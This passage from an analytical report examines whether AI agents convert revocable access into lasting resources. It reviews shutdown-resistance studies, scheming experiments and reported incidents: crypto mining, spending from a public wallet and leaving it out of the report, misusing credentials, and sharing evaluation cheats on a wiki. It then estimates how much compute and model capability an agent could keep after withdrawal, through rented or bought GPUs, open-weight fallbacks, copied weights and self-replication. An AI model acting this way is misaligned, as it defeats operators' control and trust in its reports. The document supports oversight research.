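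In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven models stop when told to. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and looked at what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator.

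In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The worst result was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in 0.1 percent of tests on SWE-bench and never on Terminal-Bench or SWE-chat. In SWE-chat, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

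The results depended heavily on the setting. In a smaller set of tests without signatures, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench was 23 percent and Qwen's was 47.5 percent. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a model that cannot check a request may be right to suspect a trick. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false shutdown request in the data the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

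The request closest to a withdrawal of resources was a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop. (Tokens are the small units of text that a language model processes.) Without signatures, agents failed to comply with this warning more often than with any other request, 21 percent of the time on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. One model, Kimi K3, responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The economics of insecure ownership would predict this faster spending, but a model may write this simply because it has learned to finish tasks.

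Clearer instructions can greatly reduce models' resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for the next problem in a series would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced that rate to between 0 and 2 percent for two of them, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that the original result is weak evidence about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

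All of these tests begin when somebody asks the agent to stop, so they don't measure what it does with its budget before then.

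## Judging from behaviour whether an agent is converting access

To judge whether a particular agent is converting access, an assessor can look at what it has already done. In 2025 and 2026, several agents used money, computing power or credentials that nobody had given them permission to use. Such incidents look like conversion, but most turn out to be something else. Three questions help to tell them apart:

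- Was the access revocable?
- Did what the agent gained outlast that access?
- Did the agent act because the access might end?

An agent has converted access if it used revocable access to gain something that outlasts that access, whatever its reason. The reason still matters for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that copies files because a user wanted a backup won't copy more when it learns that its account may close, but an agent that copies them to protect itself against closure probably will. The reason is also the hardest thing to establish, because logs often don't record why an agent acted, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice.

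### Cryptocurrency mining on ROME's training servers

The best-known case comes from *Let It Flow*, a technical report published in December 2025 by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team was building an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a training program adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins for computing work.

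The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several runs, so the team compared them with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to it. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had diverted some of its allotted GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to cryptocurrency mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks.

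The match between the alerts and the logs is fairly good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent took them or what it gained, because the account doesn't include log extracts, the model's reasoning, a wallet address, or figures for the computing power used or the coins earned. Coins in an outside wallet would have outlasted the agent's access to the GPUs. But the agent gained nothing if the mining program never worked, or if it paid into an address that nobody involved controlled.

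The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, but the phrase is ambiguous. "Instrumental" suggests that mining helped the agent reach its goal, whereas a side effect needn't help with anything. The remark that the tasks didn't require mining fits the second reading slightly better. Reinforcement learning can leave a useless habit in place if it doesn't lower the score.

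Sceptics have suggested that an outsider tricked the agent into mining, that an employee was using it to mine, or that the team misread its own records. The logs make a simple break-in unlikely, since an intruder working separately would have had no reason to act at the same times as the agent used its tools. They don't rule out instructions hidden in something the agent read, because an agent following those would also start the actions itself.

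It isn't certain which model was responsible. According to the account, the trouble arose while the team was generating example runs, for which it used several language models, but the account also attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. When Axios covered the story in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had any reason to expect its access to end.

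### Money and credits taken during a task

The motive is clearer in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 26 June, one of its internal research models was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Sepolia charges small fees in test tokens that have almost no cash value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free ones, it searched several hundred wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens, and paid the fees from it.

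In its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worth nothing. It then left this out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending 91 days later while auditing earlier runs.

The model took tokens that weren't its to use, but it didn't turn its access into a lasting resource. It spent them on the fees, and only the app the user had asked for remained. An agent preparing to lose access would have had a reason to move tokens into its own wallet. The omission also matters because an assessor can't rely on an agent's summary of its work as a list of what it acquired.

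In another case, an agent really had lost its access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test by METR, a research organisation, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The account provided for the task had run out of credits. Opus 4.6 noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the answers, so it looked online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

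Here the agent replaced one revocable resource with another, since whoever ran the free service could close it at any time. It also acted after the loss, when it could continue only by finding a substitute. 80,000 Hours argues that such shortages are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might try to get its own computing power, because models usually work under limits and have to finish before their credits run out. If so, an agent could start acquiring resources without aiming to survive.

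A shortage doesn't explain what happened in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), though. The researchers gave AI agents $500 per run to improve another AI model. The agents could see their balance, and all paid services would stop when it reached zero. The researchers paid for the agents' own thinking from a separate account. Shortly after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for that account in its workspace. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking its balance before and after each one, and the balance didn't change.

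A monitoring agent noticed this and alerted the researchers, who stopped the run and excluded it from their results. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06 at list prices. Its repeated balance checks suggest it was testing whether the requests were free. But it still had nearly all of its $500, and in the five runs that counted towards its results it spent only about 76 percent of what it was allowed. The credentials also gave it access to models that it wasn't allowed to learn from, which may be why it used them.

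The researchers could cancel the credentials, so these were no more secure than the budget. But Opus 5 could have converted its access by using the answers it obtained as training data, because the improved model would have kept some of their value after the credentials stopped working. The researchers intervened before the agent had submitted anything.

### Messages that outlasted their authors

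Agents came closest to preparing for the end of their access when they left notes for one another. In May 2026, agents began posting on an abandoned German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes thousands of them, which investigators believe were OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents also shared tips for cheating on OpenAI's evaluations, and that OpenAI considers the episode a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

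The wiki contained what SiliconANGLE calls "heartbeat" pages, which let the agents work out when their sessions were about to end. The first successful post appeared on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. Agents responded by putting up backups, and the editing stopped on 22 June. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that some posts discussed preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. One agent named a backup page so that the moderator's sweep would reach it last.

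These agents were using sessions that OpenAI could end, and their pages could stay online after those sessions closed. Some agents also wrote about termination in advance. The backups followed the deletions, as one would expect if a greater risk of loss made the agents work harder to preserve what they had. But the sequence alone doesn't establish the cause. Agents may have been making more copies anyway as more of them found the wiki, and nobody has a comparison group of agents whose pages the moderator left alone.

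An agent that cared only about its test score would also want to know how much time was left, because an answer that arrives after the session closes is worthless. An agent couldn't use its notes after its session ended. It might have left them because it wanted other agents to succeed, because it had to post in order to read other agents' posts, or because it was imitating what it found on the page. Whatever the reason, the notes would have lost their value quickly, since test answers are useless once the test changes.

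A second board appeared in July, when OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests used a file-sharing service to exchange messages. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite independent investigators who counted about 1,200 agents on it between 8 and 13 July, including about 700 that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There may have been other boards. According to Axios, volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, but they haven't confirmed much of this, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki.

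| Case | Who could end the access? | Did the gain outlast it? | Did the agent act because access might end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The training team | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Test wallet | OpenAI; the wallet's owner had never granted any | No, the agent spent the tokens | No |
| Exhausted credits | Whoever funded the account | No, the new service was also revocable | It had already ended |
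| RSIGym | The researchers | No, though the answers might have | No sign of it |
| German wiki | OpenAI and the moderator | Yes, until the moderator deleted it | Possibly |
| July message board | OpenAI | Probably, for a few days | Unclear |

### Finishing the task or preparing for withdrawal

Most of these incidents can be explained simply by agents overreaching to finish their tasks. Training rewards them for solving problems, so they learn to get around whatever stands in the way. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident supports this. As Fortune (2026) reported in August, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent of the test. A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. Agents building up reserves in case they lost access would have had little reason to concentrate on the hardest tasks.

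Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the follow-up to Schlatter and colleagues' experiment on shutdown resistance, examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal.

An assessor can test the two explanations against the logs because they predict different behaviour. An agent that only wants to finish its task will usually seek extra resources after it meets an obstacle, take about as much as the task needs, and not care whether the resources are revocable. An agent preparing for withdrawal will act while its access still works, take more than the present task needs, and accept a worse resource because it is harder to take back. The test-wallet and exhausted-credits cases clearly fit the first description. RSIGym fits neither well, since the agent had met no obstacle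 and obtained nothing lasting. The German wiki case shows some signs of preparation.

But an agent can also prepare for withdrawal so that it can finish its task. The coding agent with 500 hours of testing to complete chose the slower, secure server for that reason. Most of the agents in these incidents had tasks that lasted hours or days, so they had little to gain from a resource that would still work next year. An agent with the same habits and a year-long project might convert much more of its access.

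Incident reports are also a biased sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and grades how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, but it never took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs. METR doesn't grade whether the agent kept anything. It also includes only actions that were clearly against the user's intention, so an agent that used its budget to prepay five years of hosting, without breaking any rule, wouldn't be on the list. Conversion of that kind could be common without being reported.

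### What the experiments have varied

An experiment can show whether the risk of losing access causes conversion only if it varies that risk. The nearest existing experiment, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten models seven office-style tasks at a command line. Each task had an official route and a tempting shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. In one, the agent's team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the shortcut is to take some from another team without approval. In another, the agent answers support tickets and can leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

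They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. (With no cases in 168 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8 percent.)

| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
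|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 points, from 1.9% to 17.6% |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Make the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Call success critical | No change |
| Add existential stakes to the critical ones | −0.5 points |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 points |

So the agents responded to how useful the shortcut was, and hardly to dramatic language. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had AI models review the transcripts, and the reviews confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. The researchers then repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on three tasks. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. These results are consistent with an agent trying to finish the task.

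In two of the tasks, the company is about to shut down a machine or a training run that the agent needs. All eight versions include the coming shutdown, so the results can't show what difference it makes. The hidden notes are the shortcut most like conversion, because they would remain after the session ended. The task involving them was one of four that together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, in 960 runs. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents in that task also had an approved way to pass information to the next shift, so they had less need of a secret one.

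Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, ran an experiment in which the danger of withdrawal grows. They assigned four models the role of a company's financial manager and told them that consecutive losses would lead to dismissal. The company's files showed two years of profit and then three of loss, and each model went through the five years five times. No model falsified a report in the profitable years. The models reported a false profit in 35 percent of cases in the first year of loss, 50 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third.

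The rise looks like a response to approaching dismissal, but the company's losses accumulated at the same time, and a model might hide bad results from a board whether or not its own position depended on them. With 20 reports for each year, the rise from 35 to 70 percent also amounts to only seven reports. And the models were trying to keep the access they had rather than acquire anything, which is a different response to the same risk.

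Other experiments vary the agent's goal or the instructions that accompany it. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026), by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, put agents in four realistic settings where they could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. According to Elstner's summary, the agents almost never schemed, and the highest rate was 3 percent, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

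*SchemeArena* (2026) reports much higher rates on four older models. They schemed in 22 to 32 percent of runs with no added goal or pressure, and in 74 to 81 percent when the prompt gave them an explicit long-term goal. The gap between the baselines suggests that the choice of scenario and the definition of scheming strongly affect the measured rate. The increase with a long-term goal is what the break-even model predicts.

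None of these experiments varies the chance of losing access while holding everything else fixed. Biyani and colleagues' budget warning is a kind of withdrawal notice, but they measured whether the models stopped, not what the models tried to keep. So the break-even model's central prediction, that agents convert more when withdrawal is more likely, is still untested.

### The missing experiment

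Testing whether an agent is converting access requires a single task in four versions. The versions differ in whether the agent receives a credible notice that its access will end and whether it has a way to convert that access.

Suppose an agent has ten simulated days to run as many billing tests as it can on a cloud account. In half the runs, it can exchange the whole account on the first day for a prepaid machine that is 80 percent as fast and that nobody can withdraw. In half of the runs with this option and half of those without it, the agent finds a notice in the company's calendar that the account will close after five days, though the model will keep running. The environment is simulated, so nothing the agent acquires is real.

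Without the notice, the account is worth ten days of work and the machine eight, so the agent should keep the account. The notice reduces the account's value to five days, so the agent should switch to the machine. If the machine were only 30 percent as fast as the account, it would be worth three days, and the agent should keep the account even after reading the notice. Running the experiment at both speeds would show whether agents compare the two options or accept any replacement once they learn they will lose access.

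The exchange has to be available only on the first day. Otherwise the agent's best plan is to use the account for five days and switch just before it closes, which yields nine days of work. An experimenter who stopped watching early would then wrongly conclude that the notice had no effect. The notice must also be believable, so the agent should be able to check it against other records, and accounts that are due to close should actually close. In the versions without the notice, the calendar should contain an equally prominent message about something harmless, such as a change to the account's name.

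It would be best to permit the exchange at first. If the rules prohibit it and few agents make it, the experimenter can't tell whether the agents had no interest in it or were obeying the rules. The experimenter could then prohibit it in a later round to measure how much the rule helps.

The versions with no machine on offer show how agents react to the notice in general. They might work faster, ask for an extension, or try to copy data out of the workspace. The effect of interest is how much the notice increases conversion when the machine is available, minus any increase in improvised attempts, such as copying data out, when there is no machine. As in *Instrumental Choices*, a program should score the runs from the final state of the accounts and files, since an agent may leave an acquisition out of its report.

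Another pair of versions could distinguish between the two explanations of the incidents. Suppose the job takes only three days, so the agent can finish well before the account closes. An agent that only wants to finish has no reason to give up speed for security. If the notice still makes it switch, it presumably values the machine for something beyond the job.

The number of runs depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. To compare a conversion rate of p₁ without the notice to a rate of p₂ with it, the usual formula for the number of runs in each group is:

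n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80 percent.

| Rate without notice | Rate with notice | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |

Distinguishing a 5 percent rate from a 10 percent rate takes about 430 runs per group, or 1,720 for all four. *Instrumental Choices* had 210 runs of each version, enough to detect such a difference only about half the time. If agents without the machine make improvised attempts in 5 percent of runs, each group needs about 730 runs, because the experimenter then has to subtract one uncertain difference from another.

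These figures are calculated as if each run were independent, but 430 runs of one task mostly show how agents handle that task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the others. When they allowed for the small number of tasks, the plausible range was 5 to 27 points. Writing 40 versions of the task and running each about 11 times would be better than running one version 430 times.

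Reproducing all 1,680 runs of *Instrumental Choices* costs around $300, or about 18 cents each. At that price, running the four groups would also cost about $300. Longer tasks and more expensive models would raise this, but a company deciding whether to give an agent a large budget could easily afford the test.

A result of zero would also be useful. If an agent never converts in 430 runs with the notice and the machine, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.7 percent. That is reassuring for an agent that will receive such a notice once a year, but a company running 10,000 copies could still see up to 70 conversions each time it announced a closure.

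### Models that recognise tests, and models that play a part

A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of such awareness in 1,680 transcripts, and in one of those runs the model took the shortcut anyway. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

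This is a particular problem for the proposed experiment because the notice could reveal the test. Stories about AI systems facing shutdown are common, and so are published tests of such systems. Suppose the notice raises conversion from 5 to 10 percent among agents that don't suspect a test, but half the agents that read it realise they are being tested and leave the account alone. The experimenter would then see 5 percent in both groups and conclude that the notice had no effect. A better comparison message would be equally suspicious but leave the agent's own access unaffected, such as a notice that another team's account is about to close.

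Role-play causes the opposite error, because a model may act out a struggle for survival when the prompt reads like the start of one. The agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) were told in their prompt that their primary goal was "to survive by maintaining your personal power in 13 rounds," so their behaviour can't show that such a goal arises without being requested. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 percent of trials under the standard prompt, but in only 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts, and several other models never attacked. The percentages in this comparison are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials.

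Lu and colleagues' second experiment has a similar weakness. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system must either accept its own destruction or do something harmful, then asked each model for a "superficial" thought to show to users and an "inner" thought that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1 percent of its superficial thoughts and 93 percent of its inner ones. This difference could mean that the model hides its real preferences, but it could just as well mean that a model asked for a secret thought writes the kind that fictional characters have. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose the harmful option in either kind of thought, and refused to answer in about two thirds of cases.

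So the notice should read like a routine message from an IT department. It should mention the account but not the agent's survival, and leave the agent to work out what the closure means for its job.

A company that already runs many agents could study this without simulation, using the account closures and budget cuts it makes anyway. It could choose at random which agents hear about a change a week early and which hear on the day, then compare what the two groups buy, copy and prepay during that week. The agents would have no test to recognise, because the notices would be real. Their purchases would also be real, so the company would need to set spending limits and be ready to reverse whatever it found.

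## Estimating how much working power could survive withdrawal

An agent that converts access at every opportunity may still have very little working power after withdrawal. Working power is how much an agent can get done per day with everything it can use. The surviving share is its working power at a stated time after withdrawal, divided by its working power before. If an agent completed 200 tests a day with its company's resources and completes 10 a day one month after losing them, its surviving share at one month is 5 percent.

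### Measuring before and after

The assessor first needs a unit of work that appears in the agent's logs, such as tests completed or faults closed. If the agent's jobs vary too much for that, the assessor can count hours of use on accelerators (chips built for AI, such as Nvidia's H100). These hours are easy to count, but they measure computing used rather than work completed, so they overstate the surviving working power if the agent has to switch to a worse model. An average over a normal month is better than a figure from a single day, when the agent might be idle.

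The assessor then estimates the agent's working power a day, a month and a year after withdrawal. For each date, the steps are:

1. List what the agent could still use, leaving out everything with a residual usefulness of zero.
2. Reduce each item by its decay rate.
3. For each thing the work requires, calculate how much work per day the remaining amount would support.
4. Take the smallest of these figures and divide it by the old working power.

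Different losses show up at each of the three dates. After a day, some login sessions may still be active, and services the agent has already paid for may still run. After a month, most of those sessions and services have ended, and a bank or court may have frozen the agent's money. After a year, the hardware has aged and newer models are better than the one the agent used.

The surviving share doesn't count anything that works without the agent. For example, a five-year hosting contract keeps the billing software online, but it adds nothing to working power because the agent can't use the contract for anything else. An agent could therefore have a surviving share of zero and still have secured most of what it wanted.

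### Why the holdings do not add up

An agent needs a model to make decisions, computing power to run the model, and usually money to pay for the computing power. If any of these is missing, the others are useless, so the scarcest one limits the agent's working power. Economists call this a fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production function.

Suppose the coding agent ran 100 tests a day. After withdrawal it has a server that can run 30 a day and enough cash to rent computing power for 20 more. It has also found a free model that can handle 80 of the 100. The server and the cash do add up, because both provide computing power, and together they support 50 tests a day. The model could handle more than that, so computing power is the limit:

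surviving share = smallest of (80, 30 + 20) / 100 = 50 percent

Without the model, the share would be zero however much cash the agent had. A perfect model would leave it at 50 percent, but doubling the cash would raise it to 70 percent.

The coding agent also needs permission to work on the company's software. Once it loses the login, it can test only the copy of the code it kept, which goes out of date as the company changes the original. The surviving share soon falls to zero if the assessor counts only useful work on the company's billing system, but stays at 50 percent if the assessor counts any software testing for anyone. The assessor has to choose a definition before starting, and the right choice depends on whether the concern is this job or what the agent could do elsewhere.

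Plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another, which the formula ignores. For example, an agent with a weak model and plenty of computing power can attempt a hard task ten times and keep the best result. The smallest figure will therefore sometimes be a slightly low estimate of working power.

### A million dollars against a thousand accelerators

Suppose a much larger agent uses 1,000 accelerators supplied by its operator and has moved $1 million to an outside account. The operator then withdraws everything it supplied, and the agent rents accelerators with the money. We assume for now that the agent can still run a model as good as its old one.

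EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. At $2.74, the agent's $1 million buys about 365,000 accelerator-hours. That is enough to run 1,000 accelerators for 15 days, or about 42 accelerators, 4.2 percent of the original 1,000, for a year.

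| Price per hour | Hours bought | Time at the old scale | Accelerators for a year | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 500,000 | 21 days | 57 | 5.7% |
| $2.50 | 400,000 | 17 days | 46 | 4.6% |
| $2.74 | 365,000 | 15 days | 42 | 4.2% |
| $3.53 | 283,000 | 12 days | 32 | 3.2% |

An assessor should use the rental price on the day of the assessment, because it changes quickly. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, only weeks after the index of completed rentals had been rising. But no price in this range changes the rough size of the estimate.

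How the agent spends the money matters far more than the price.

| Spending plan, at $2.74 an hour | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scale until the money runs out | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over a month | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over a year | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

All three plans buy the same number of hours. An agent would choose the first if it had a deadline or expected a bank to freeze its account soon. It would choose the last if it mainly needed to be present, for example to keep watch over something. A percentage therefore means very little without a date and a spending plan, and "fifteen days of its former work" describes this agent's position better than "4 percent".

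The share that survives also depends on the agent's original size. Renting one accelerator costs about $24,000 a year, so an agent that had used 40 could keep all of its working power for a year with the same million dollars. The coding agent's budget of $2,000 a month would cover one accelerator. A small agent that could save most of its budget might lose almost no computing power, while a very large one could save a great deal of money and still keep only a few percent of its original power.

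### Rented computing power is revocable too

The agent in this example has money that its old operator can't take back, but it spends that money on a cloud account that the new provider can close in minutes. The provider, rather than the operator, can now cut the agent off, so whether the agent is any safer depends on how the provider behaves.

Suppose the agent spreads its money over a year, and at the end of each month there is a one in ten chance that the provider closes the account. If no one else will then rent to the agent, it can expect 7.2 months of use out of 12, as in the earlier comparison of rented and owned servers, and its average share over the year falls from 4.2 to 2.5 percent. If it instead loses only a week before starting again with another provider, its average share is 4.1 percent.

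So the chance that any one provider closes the account matters less than whether the closures are connected. If providers close accounts for unrelated reasons, the agent loses a few days of work. But if one provider's discovery leads others to refuse the agent, or leads a bank to freeze the money that pays them all, the agent loses every provider at once. This can happen even when the agent's holdings look varied, because they may all depend on one account.

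An agent that buys hardware no longer depends on a rental company. At an illustrative price of $30,000 for an accelerator and its share of a server, the agent could buy 33 accelerators with its $1 million instead of renting 42 for a year. It would do less work in the first year, but would still have the machines in the second, when a renting agent would have run out of money. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 15 months, not counting electricity and space. Whoever provides the electricity and space can still switch the machines off.

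### Which model the agent could still use

The calculation so far has assumed that the agent can run a model as good as its old one. But the best models are closed, meaning people can use them only through services the developer controls. If the developer cuts off the agent, it can't run its old model, no matter how many accelerators it has.

The agent could fall back on an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so this is the closest an agent can get to a model that cannot be withdrawn.

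Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much worse such a fallback would be. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

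The lag changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Among the other major releases Raschka examined, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. He also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

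Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months for long tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to the public tests. If so, the private figure is a better guide to how well the fallback would do an agent's real work.

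A lag of some months tends to reduce the surviving share either almost completely or hardly at all. According to Mozilla, both open-weight and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models can also do tasks of 8 to 12 hours, which open-weight models can do about four months later. Suppose these longer tasks made up a fifth of the large agent's work. The fallback model could still do the other four fifths. Since the agent has computing power for only 4.2 percent of its old work, it can spend all of it on tasks the fallback can handle, and its surviving share stays at about 4.2 percent.

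If an agent's goal depends on the hardest tasks, however, its surviving share is zero until open-weight models catch up with the model it lost, which could take three months or ten. Until then, its savings can only cover the cost of waiting.

An agent might copy its own model's weights before withdrawal instead of falling back on an open-weight model afterwards. The copy starts with a lead over open-weight models, but it stays the same while they improve. If they lag by three months, then after three months the copy is no better than a model anyone can download for free. A copy of an unreleased model would keep its lead longer because it starts further ahead. Either way, a copied frontier model loses its relative value faster than most resources an agent could hold, even though nobody can take it back.

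The agent would also need hardware large enough to run the copy. This requirement is easier to meet with the open-weight fallback. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. A year after withdrawal, an agent might be able to do its old work on a desktop computer, though much more slowly than on a thousand accelerators.

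An agent that consists mostly of text files, as described in *Personality Self-Replicators*, can switch models even more easily when a provider refuses it, because its files work with any sufficiently capable model. The essay says that only the most sophisticated models can currently keep an agent running for long, but it predicts that more models will be able to, including open ones. Each one that becomes available removes a party who could withdraw the agent's access.

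### What saved money will buy later

The lowest cost of reaching particular AI benchmark scores has fallen by an average of 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average trend would have given about 47-fold, so the rate for a particular kind of work can be very far from the average.

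This changes the estimate for the agent with $1 million. If it spends evenly over a year and always uses the cheapest model that can do its old work, its surviving share is 4.2 percent at first, 5.2 percent after a month and about 54 percent after a year. If it waits a year before spending the money, it can buy about 198 days of its former work instead of 15.

Most of this gain comes from better models rather than cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of a benchmark score has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares proportional rates of decline, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year. An agent that kept running the same copied model would benefit only from cheaper computing, so its share after a year would be about 6 percent. Reaching 54 percent would require spending the money on newer models.

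There are several reasons to treat 54 percent as a high estimate. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases its figure of about 47 percent a quarter on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Maintaining software for months requires other abilities, and the cost of that work may fall more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the work gets no harder. The cheap model in the science example belongs to OpenAI, which can refuse to serve the agent.

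An agent limited to open-weight models might still do well. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Running such models on rented hardware costs between 12 and 35 cents per million output tokens if the hardware is always busy with many requests at once. An agent that leaves a rented accelerator idle half the time pays twice as much per token.

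The falling price doesn't necessarily make conversion more attractive, because a company budget gains as much buying power as cash does. It also helps everyone else. If the operator gives a replacement agent the budget that used to pay for 1,000 accelerators, the replacement's output also rises 13-fold in a year. The old agent would then be doing 54 percent of the work it used to do, but only 4.2 percent of what its replacement does. The 54 percent figure matters for tasks of a fixed size, such as keeping one company's software running, while the 4.2 percent figure matters for competitive tasks, such as trading or attacking a defended computer system.

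### Copying itself to other people's machines

So far the agent has paid for its computing power, but it could also try to install copies of itself on other people's machines. Safety researchers call this self-replication when the copy includes everything it needs to run. Recent models are much better at it than those of a year earlier.

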